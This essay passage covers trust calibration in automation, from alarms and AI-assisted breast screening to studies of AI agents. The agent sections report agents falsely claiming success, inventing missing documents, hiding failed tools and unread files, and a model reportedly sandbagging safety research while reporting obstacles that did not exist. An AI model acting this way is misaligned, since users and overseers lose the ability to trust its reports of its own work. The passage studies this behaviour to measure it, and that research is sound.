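Whether people can check an alarm, and how busy they are, also affects how they respond to it. Manzey and colleagues (2014) first gave participants no way to verify an alarm, and many of those with inaccurate alarms ignored them. When participants could look at the underlying data, Schuler reports, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. But when the other task became more demanding, they began to ignore alarms again. People who ignore alarms may have no time to check, and if so, telling them to be more vigilant will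 not help unless someone also reduces their other work.

Random inspections are a poor way to estimate how often the waterworks alarm misses faults, because nearly all of them would find a working pump even if the alarm were broken. Simulating 30 faults would be much more informative. If the alarm caught them all, the operator could be 95% confident, by Hanley's rule, that it misses no more than one in ten faults of the kind simulated.

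## Breast screening: scans on which the software finds nothing

Simulating faults is one way to learn how often an all clear is false. In breast screening, health services can also follow women for years after an all clear and count those who turn out to have cancer. As in the control room, what people are looking for is rare. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, examine mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from women who mostly have no symptoms, and decide whom to recall for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan, and radiologists are in short supply.

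### What a scan without marks tells the reader

Older software marked suspicious areas on the image, and a reader who saw no marks could take that as an all clear. Most of the marks were wrong, and readers learned to dismiss most of them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which a program called R2 ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two marks on each woman's scans. Scans with no marks were unusual, so the absence of marks may have been more informative to readers than their presence.

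Newer software also gives the whole examination a score for the risk of cancer, often from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports such scores for 13,896 examinations, a sample with a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. The software gave scores of 1 to 7 to 73% of the examinations with a negative outcome and 11% of those with cancer. By Bayes' rule, a score of 7 or below divides the odds of cancer by almost seven. If about 7 women in 1,000 have a cancer that will be found at screening or in the next two years, the figure among women with such a score is about 1 in 1,000.

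The score was much less useful for the cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Only 3% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening had a score of 7 or less, compared with 36% of *interval cancers*, which were found between screenings. A low score is therefore good evidence that a radiologist would find no cancer, but weaker evidence that the patient has none.

### Cancers that older software left unmarked

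A British trial tested ImageChecker with 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Each reader saw every case once with the marks and once without, and the marks made no significant difference to average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that readers changed their decision on the same case between the two viewings about 28% of the time. Readers who were unsure about a normal scan without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it. The researchers suspected that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. That helps with normal scans, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how the reassurance affected decisions on those.

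The researchers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers in the right place, marked 11 only in the wrong place and left 9 without any mark. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the set with the software's output. They missed so many cancers that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

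| Cases | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers without marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal scans without marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, but that was only part of the explanation. Six of the most experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the scan. Readers with the software recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

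The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the comparison only after seeing the first results. But a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. The readers without software did better, even though fewer of them were radiologists (6 of 19, compared with 12 of the 20 with software).

The set also misled readers about how far they could rely on an unmarked scan. In each of the earlier trial's three sets, one or two unmarked scans showed cancer and six to eleven were normal. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked scans showed cancer, and nobody had told the readers of the change. Their trust may have been reasonable for the software they remembered, but not all of them noticed that it was no longer justified. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers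 as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting. As with alarms, the readers could see the drop in false marks more easily than the rise in misses.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching early when there were no marks, as people did in the laboratory when they made omission errors. This would be complacency, and hiding the marks until readers have finished searching should help. Or readers may have seen something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. This would be automation bias, which can happen even after a thorough search.

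A recent experiment with modern software and a better comparison had a similar result. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Each reader was compared with themselves, but all of them used the AI second, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's effect from any effect of order.

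Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This decline of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. It suggests that readers often looked at the cancer and dismissed it, although an average over the whole scan could hide a larger change at the cancer itself.

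Wrong marks did less harm than misses. On normal scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' rate of correct decisions rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, describes one such scan, with marks that had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, and two did with AI. Readers may have taken a mark with a low score as reassurance. Because readers can dismiss false marks but extra marks slow them down, the researchers recommend that manufacturers reduce misses without adding marks. Those two aims conflict for any given model, because a lower threshold for marking catches more cancers but also produces more marks.

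### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by a wrong AI rating. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from nothing abnormal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, making them correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

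| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 40 test mammograms, these figures give the inexperienced radiologists an overall accuracy of about 62%. Copying every suggestion from the software would have scored 70%. The very experienced group scored about 71%, barely better than copying. This group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

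The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, since no hospital would keep a system with that error rate for long. It is more useful for showing how quickly trust forms on weak evidence. By Hanley's rule, ten correct ratings in a row exclude only error rates above about 30%, the same rate the radiologists then encountered. Many of the errors were wrong warnings rather than false all clears, and inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was more serious than the truth.

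Radiologists do not always defer to software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test in which either an AI or a person gave a first opinion and a human reader then gave a second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. Final decisions were still less accurate overall when the AI gave the first opinion, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms. The readers may have expected false alarms from the AI and discounted them. That would be calibrated compliance, but it would not help them catch cancers the AI missed.

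### The Swedish trial

Experiments in which the software misses many cancers show how people behave when it fails, but not whether they do better or worse with it in ordinary use, where it fails less often. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this in Sweden's national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two ways of reading their scans. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening.

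In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were to switch on these marks only after finishing their own reading. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women.

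| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings and raising almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 9% to 51%.

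When the AI gave an all clear, it removed one of the two human readings but never both. The Norwegian figures suggest that few cancers would be missed as a result. Of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found there, 69 had scores below 10, and 21 of those had been picked out by only one of the two readers. With a single reader per scan, about half of the 21 would have been missed, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found. To make up for this, the AI's marks and scores had to help radiologists find only a few more cancers among the remaining scans.

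The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, an effect they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows that it is common among high-scoring scans should miss fewer cancers. The same tendency to be influenced by the software did harm in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, but the MASAI scores were a good guide to risk. The bias still works against any woman whose cancer gets a low score, because the one radiologist who reads her scan has reason to expect nothing.

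That harm could fall unevenly across types of cancer. Radiologists with AI found more cancers of most kinds than those without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which are sometimes hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers tend to get low scores. But a single figure for accuracy would not show a weakness of this kind.

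The gain in detection also grew during the trial, from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% among all the women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software, and perhaps trusting it more, as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. Radiologists can learn from this feedback how often a high score is right, but almost nothing about low scores, because women who are not recalled have no further tests.

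### Counting false all clears

Evidence of false all clears comes later, from the women who are not recalled. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines an interval cancer as a primary breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the woman's last scheduled one. When a woman finds a lump, sees a doctor and has a biopsy, her diagnosis does not depend on the software or the radiologist who cleared her. Interval cancers are therefore a natural count of false all clears, and they are the trial's main outcome.

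The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. When these are included in the totals, screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI, a sensitivity of 80.5%, and 262 of 355 without it, or 73.8%.

Among women not diagnosed with cancer at screening, about 1 in 640 of those screened with AI had an interval cancer, compared with about 1 in 570 of those screened without it. An all clear from either kind of screening was right more than 99.8% of the time, mostly because the disease is rare. More than 99% of the women were not found to have cancer, either at screening or afterwards.

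The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of this size, a trial would need nearly 1.2 million women. Headlines and summaries often omit this uncertainty. For example, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) said that AI had achieved a 12% reduction.

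The trial was designed to test whether reading scans with AI and fewer radiologists was acceptably safe. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers than with two radiologists. The data rule out an increase above 18%, so the method narrowly passed. This is good evidence that saving radiologists' time did not lead to many more false all clears, but it is not evidence that there were fewer.

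Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance differences between the groups. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that would have shown up at a later screening, so the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. The types of cancer are mostly reassuring, since the increase was largely in small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. A fall in the number of advanced cancers at the next screening round would be stronger evidence that earlier detection helped.

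Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of false all clears. Some begin to grow after the scan, so the all clear was true when it was given. Others were present but invisible, so the all clear was false even though no one made a mistake. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers and sort them into true negatives, scans with minimal signs, and false negatives. Only the false negatives were scans on which a reader had overlooked something that should have led to a recall. The count can also be too low, because a slow-growing cancer that a reader overlooks may stay hidden until the next screening and then be counted as detected by screening.

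These problems matter a great deal for estimating the absolute error rate, but less for comparing two randomly assigned groups, since new and invisible cancers should be about equally common in both.

### Clearing scans without a human reader

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every scan. Letting software clear some scans alone would save more work but could miss cancers. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* explored this trade-off in 2,652 examinations from earlier studies. If software had cleared every examination with a score of 5 or less, radiologists would have had 47% less to read, but 7% of the cancers would have been missed. With a limit of 2, the figures would have been 17% and 1%.

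A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried the idea in a working screening service. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that 31,301 women took part between 2022 and 2024. The Transpara software classified low-risk scans as normal and passed the rest to two radiologists, who read them with its help. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*, the software cleared 19,917 scans alone. The radiologists needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, or 64% fewer.

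Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The increase in detection came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

The 62,602 readings are exactly two for each woman, because radiologists also read every scan in the usual way for comparison. No woman's all clear depended on the software alone. The trial therefore measured what this way of working would have found, without actually screening women that way. Its results cover cancers found at screening, not interval cancers.

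The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how many cancers the skipped readings would have found. If "low risk" in Spain corresponded to scores of 1 to 7, and 3% of the cancers found by ordinary reading had such scores, then about five of the 198 cancers that ordinary reading found in Spain would have been among the cleared scans. Finding those five took nearly 40,000 readings, or roughly 7,000 to 8,000 per cancer. Two radiologists would have missed most of the other cancers in the cleared scans anyway. In the remaining scans, the radiologists found many more than five extra cancers, so a method that skips most readings could find more cancers overall.

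The harm from a false all clear also depends on how soon a woman is screened again. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who found that the cancers AI missed were usually small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. They concluded that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results", but limited this conclusion to annual screening. Women in Sweden are screened every 18 to 24 months, so a missed cancer would have up to twice as long to grow.

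Better evidence on accuracy would not settle who is responsible when the software clears a woman with cancer. Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for more work on the legal and safety questions. DenseBreast-info, an information service on breast imaging, says that software alone performs about as well as specialists, but that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

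### Why trust is easier to calibrate here

Breast screening involves looking for the same disease in similar images year after year. A standard examination in the Swedish trial consisted of two views of each breast from one make of machine, so the software's accuracy on the first 50,000 women is a good guide to its accuracy on the next 50,000. Researchers can also measure its errors by comparing its results with biopsies and cancer registries, and a programme can set the number of human readers according to the risk at each score.

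No radiologist could calibrate their trust this way from experience alone. Most radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 scans a year. At the trial's rates, about eight of the women each of them clears in a year would later have an interval cancer diagnosed, months or years after the reading and often at another clinic. A programme that follows 100,000 women can do this calibration and then decide for its radiologists which scans need a second look.

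The measured rate still depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The software detected 54% of the cancers and the first human reader 44%. Both figures are far below the 74% for ordinary reading in MASAI, partly because ordinary reading there used two readers and partly because longer follow-up reveals more cancers.

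Error rates also change when conditions do. When the researchers ran Google's software on live cases at 12 sites, the scans differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. A new version of the software can also change the error rate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same program. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Half as many of these cancers therefore scored below 10 with the newer version, which made a score below 10 a better sign that radiologists would find no cancer. The scoring of interval cancers did not improve, with 45.0% getting the top score from the older version and 44.5% from the newer. Programmes can make this comparison before they switch versions, because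 they keep old scans with known outcomes.

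## Tests of AI agents: how often a report of success is false

Researchers who test AI agents can often tell at once whether a report of success is false, because they control the system the agent worked in and can inspect what it left behind. A breast screening programme has to wait years to learn which of its all clears were false.

An agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act. The model reads a request and writes out an action, such as searching a database, opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the action with one of the agent's *tools* and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This may go on for a few steps or hundreds, until the model writes a final report for the user. The software keeps a log of every action and result, but users often see only the report.

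### How researchers decide that a report is false

One method compares the report with the final state of the system. Researchers specify what a database should contain if the agent does the task properly, and a program checks the database against that specification. If an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through but the database shows no refund, the report is false. Advani calls this *false success*. The other method compares the report with the agent's own log. If an agent claims to have read every file in a folder but the log shows that it never opened some of them, the report is an overclaim.

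The two methods catch different errors. Suppose a customer asks to cancel the later of two bookings, but the agent cancels the earlier one and reports that it has cancelled a booking as requested. The log shows a cancellation, so the mistake is visible only in the final state. An agent that skips half the files in a review but reports checking them all has overclaimed, even if its list of faults is complete and correct.

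Neither method requires anyone to decide whether the agent meant to mislead. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "deception" but defines it without reference to motives. "Upward deception", a term from research on employees who mislead their bosses, occurs when the final report indicates that the agent achieved the user's goal but the log shows that it failed. A high rate of "deception" is therefore not in itself evidence that agents set out to deceive.

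### Why the rate runs from 3% to 75.8%

Advani collected 9,876 recorded runs from the public results of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program checks each run by comparing the final state of the system with the state the task required. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 runs failed.

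Advani classified what the agents had told customers in those runs by searching their closing messages for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" counted as a claim of success, while "I'm unable to" or an announcement that a human would take over counted as an honest report of failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the phrase search in 91.5% of cases.

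| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The highest figure comes from AppWorld, where agents end each task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with an explicit verdict, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

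Part of the gap between the AppWorld and tau2-bench rates comes from which runs they count. The AppWorld rate leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without giving a verdict, whereas the tau2-bench rates include unclear messages. Counting only failures with a clear message raises the tau2-bench rates to 54% for the airline and 63% for the shop, which removes more than half of the difference between the shop and AppWorld. The AppWorld models were also older, with GPT-4o among the newest.

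How often agents falsely report success also depends on the task. Within AppWorld, agents reported success in 94.5% of failed tasks involving the music service Spotify, but in 65.2% of those involving Amazon. Advani's explanation is that an order or a payment either exists or doesn't, while a music task consists mostly of looking things up, so an agent can plausibly claim to have finished without having changed anything. Agents also reported success more often when they failed the easiest tasks (88.2%) than when they failed the hardest (70.1%). On easy tasks, agents that admitted failure had made an average of 37 calls to the apps, while those that falsely reported success had made 23 and apparently stopped early without noticing that anything was missing.

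The 3% rate for the telephone company suggests a possible remedy, which is to let the customer check the agent's work. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent can change the system. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer can also act on it and see whether the problem has gone away, so an agent that announces a repair too soon may hear that the phone still doesn't work. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since it rests on a single setting with 15 false successes. Vague wording doesn't explain the low rate, because the share of unclear messages was about the same as for the airline. But the phrase search counted handing the customer to a human as an honest failure, and the rate could be low because telephone problems call for that more often.

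These differences affect how reliable a claim of completion is. If every successful run ended with such a claim, the claim was right about 89% of the time for the airline and 99.6% of the time for the telephone company. Overall, 89% of the telephone runs succeeded, so someone who assumed a telephone run had succeeded without reading its closing message would be right about as often as someone who relied on an airline agent's claim.

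Averages across models hide differences nearly as large. On tau2-bench, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Advani read that reasoning and found that it rarely included a check of the system's state. The model mostly reasoned that the action should have worked and then moved on to informing the customer.

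### Broken tools and missing files

Advani's data show what agents reported when they happened to fail, whereas Guo and colleagues made failure certain. They wrote 200 simple tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and blocked each one with an obstacle, such as disabling the tool for opening files. The right response was to report the problem. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each of 11 models had done so, and counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that it had simulated its results, even inside an invented file.

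| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file will not open | Answering without reporting this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering as if the file contained it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file will not open, but a similar one will | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
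| The document does not exist online | Not reporting that the download failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In 45% of runs of the tasks with a nonexistent document, the agents wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. A user who checked the folder would have found the file.

No model was honest about every kind of failure. GPT-5 reported every nonexistent document, but concealed the failed download in 72.5% of the tasks where the download tool was missing. Llama 3.1 almost never passed off the similar file as the right one, but concealed the failed download in 97.5% of the tasks without the tool. With about 40 tasks per obstacle, chance could move a single model's figure by about 15 percentage points either way, but not by 70. A user who had seen GPT-5 report that a document did not exist would have been wrong to conclude that it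 generally reports failed downloads. As with the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, users have to decide separately for each kind of failure whether to trust the system.

Some of the concealment came from the fixed answer format that many tasks required, such as a choice between A, B, C and D. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An agent that has to choose a letter has no obvious place to mention that a file would not open. Even without the requirement, around half or more of each model's failures went unreported.

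The researchers made every task impossible, so the percentages in the table describe what agents do once they are stuck. They don't measure how often agents get stuck or what share of all reports are false. The behaviour is still relevant because broken tools and missing files are ordinary events.

### File reviews that the agents could have finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this objection by giving agents tasks without obstacles. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five tasks, each a review of a folder of files. The agent turns a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief, checks mathematical proofs, audits the security of a billing service, reviews the configuration of a computer network, or decides whether a payments program is ready for release. Each folder is small enough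 for every model to take in at once. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, and put no pressure on them to finish quickly or report good news.

Twelve models each did every review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three reviews of code. The proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, as they would for a paying customer. A program used the log to work out which files each agent had opened. It was intentionally generous, counting a file as opened if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file.

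Even so, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning what it had left unread.

| Model | Read some of every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review falsely | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
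| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

At most 47% of the claims of a complete review were true. That figure assumes that all 366 agents that had opened every file reported a complete review, in addition to the 409 false reports. Under that assumption, a claim of a complete review raised the probability that the agent had opened every file only from 32% to 47%.

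To measure the effect of the gaps, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each folder before the test. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The misses depended on how much the agents read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the rest, while readers of a false claim would have had no reason to look.

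Agents that met the generous standard by opening every file still missed about a third of the defects. Nearly a fifth of their runs had read less than half of the lines, which helps explain the misses. Under a stricter standard that requires an agent to read every line, more than 80% of all runs would have counted as incomplete.

The definition is less generous to agents in another respect, because it counts silence about unread material as misleading. A sensible reviewer may search a folder for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, and a report that doesn't mention this is incomplete rather than false. Readers who object to this can use the figure for explicit false claims, which is 52.8% of incomplete runs. But the agents had been asked how they scoped the review, so their silence on that point is harder to excuse.

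Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each report. It could not have wrongly counted a file as unread, because a program had already determined from the log which files the agent had opened, but it could have misunderstood a qualification in the report. In Advani's comparison, GPT-5 and a human classified closing messages the same way 83.5% of the time. If the judge in OverclaimBench erred as often as that suggests, and always against the agents, explicit false claims would fall from 52.8% of incomplete runs to about 36%.

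A more serious reservation is that Smyth and colleagues developed the reviews by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the folders large and the evidence scattered partly because simpler reviews did not reliably produce overclaiming. Their percentages therefore apply to long, tedious reviews. Agents probably overclaim less on short ones, though people most want to hand over the long ones.

Better coverage did not make the reports more truthful. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told agents either to do all the work themselves or to divide it among *subagents*, which the main agent starts and supervises. With subagents, more runs covered every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. More capable models from the same developer were no more likely to disclose a gap than less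 capable ones.

### What developers report about their newest models

Most of the models in these studies already have successors. Developers describe their pre-release tests of these newer models in documents called *system cards*, some of which include figures on false reports.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's system card of June 2026, puts the share of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of 100 runs. Both results may be right, because they concern different tasks and may count different things as dishonest. But a user who knew only the 4.6% figure and asked Fable 5 for a long file review would have trusted its report far too much.

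OpenAI had published a similar improvement a year earlier. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the rate of "coding deception" was 47.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and 16.5% for GPT-5. The launch video first showed 50% for GPT-5, above a bar drawn for a much smaller number, and OpenAI later corrected the figure.

Google has published comparisons of its Gemini 4 models without the underlying rates. It told the press that Gemini 4 Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks earlier, according to News' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon had the company's lowest fabrication rate so far in internal tests of its coding tool. Without the actual rates, neither statement helps a user decide how many of a model's reports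 to check.

Newer models do not always report more truthfully. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models the company released in November 2026 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This differs from an unprompted false report, but it is another case of honesty declining from one release to the next.

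Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI says this limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can establish, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Google's newer models also show more signs of this, as thezvi notes of the first of them in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A model that recognises a test of honesty will probably report more carefully than it does in ordinary work, so published rates of false reports are more likely to be too low than too high. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by wording their prompts as everyday requests.

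### Why models overclaim

The leading explanation for false reports of success is that training rewards the appearance of success. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers improve it by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model, and it often gives a single score to the whole attempt. If the grader sees only the agent's report, a convincing false report can score as well as a true one, and a report that admits a gap may score worse than either. Longer tasks take the agent more steps to complete, but no more steps to claim as complete.

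Developers have direct evidence for this explanation because they can inspect their own graders. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Advani's experiments also support the explanation, since AI judges rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete whether or not the runs had succeeded. Such judges would reward the wrong behaviour if they served as graders in training. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that OverclaimBench does not test this explanation, because they could observe only the finished models.

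An investigation OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how hard it is, even for the company that built a model, to trace one of its habits to its origin. thezvi quotes the researchers in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. They had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They gave the model matched programming tasks, presented as research on either AI safety or making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the hidden scoring points in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

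The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points during it, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account of the investigation by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One grader gave higher scores to quietly doing less than to openly refusing, as the leading explanation predicts, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. A set of examples used at another stage of training also seemed to contribute. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model was overcautious about safety research and reluctant to refuse outright.

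The same investigation gives some evidence on whether false reports are deliberate. In one case, researchers asked Astra to export some data, and the model left part of it out and decided not to mention this in its summary. Astra's written reasoning contained explicit decisions like this in only 0.25% of the safety-related tasks that OpenAI's staff gave it. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back. The 0.25% is a minimum, because a model can have a tendency that it does not write down.

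Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation that does not blame the graders. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training would not distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model that had learned only to claim completion would look honest until someone gave it a task long enough to be worth skimping on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks, which fits both this explanation and the one about graders.

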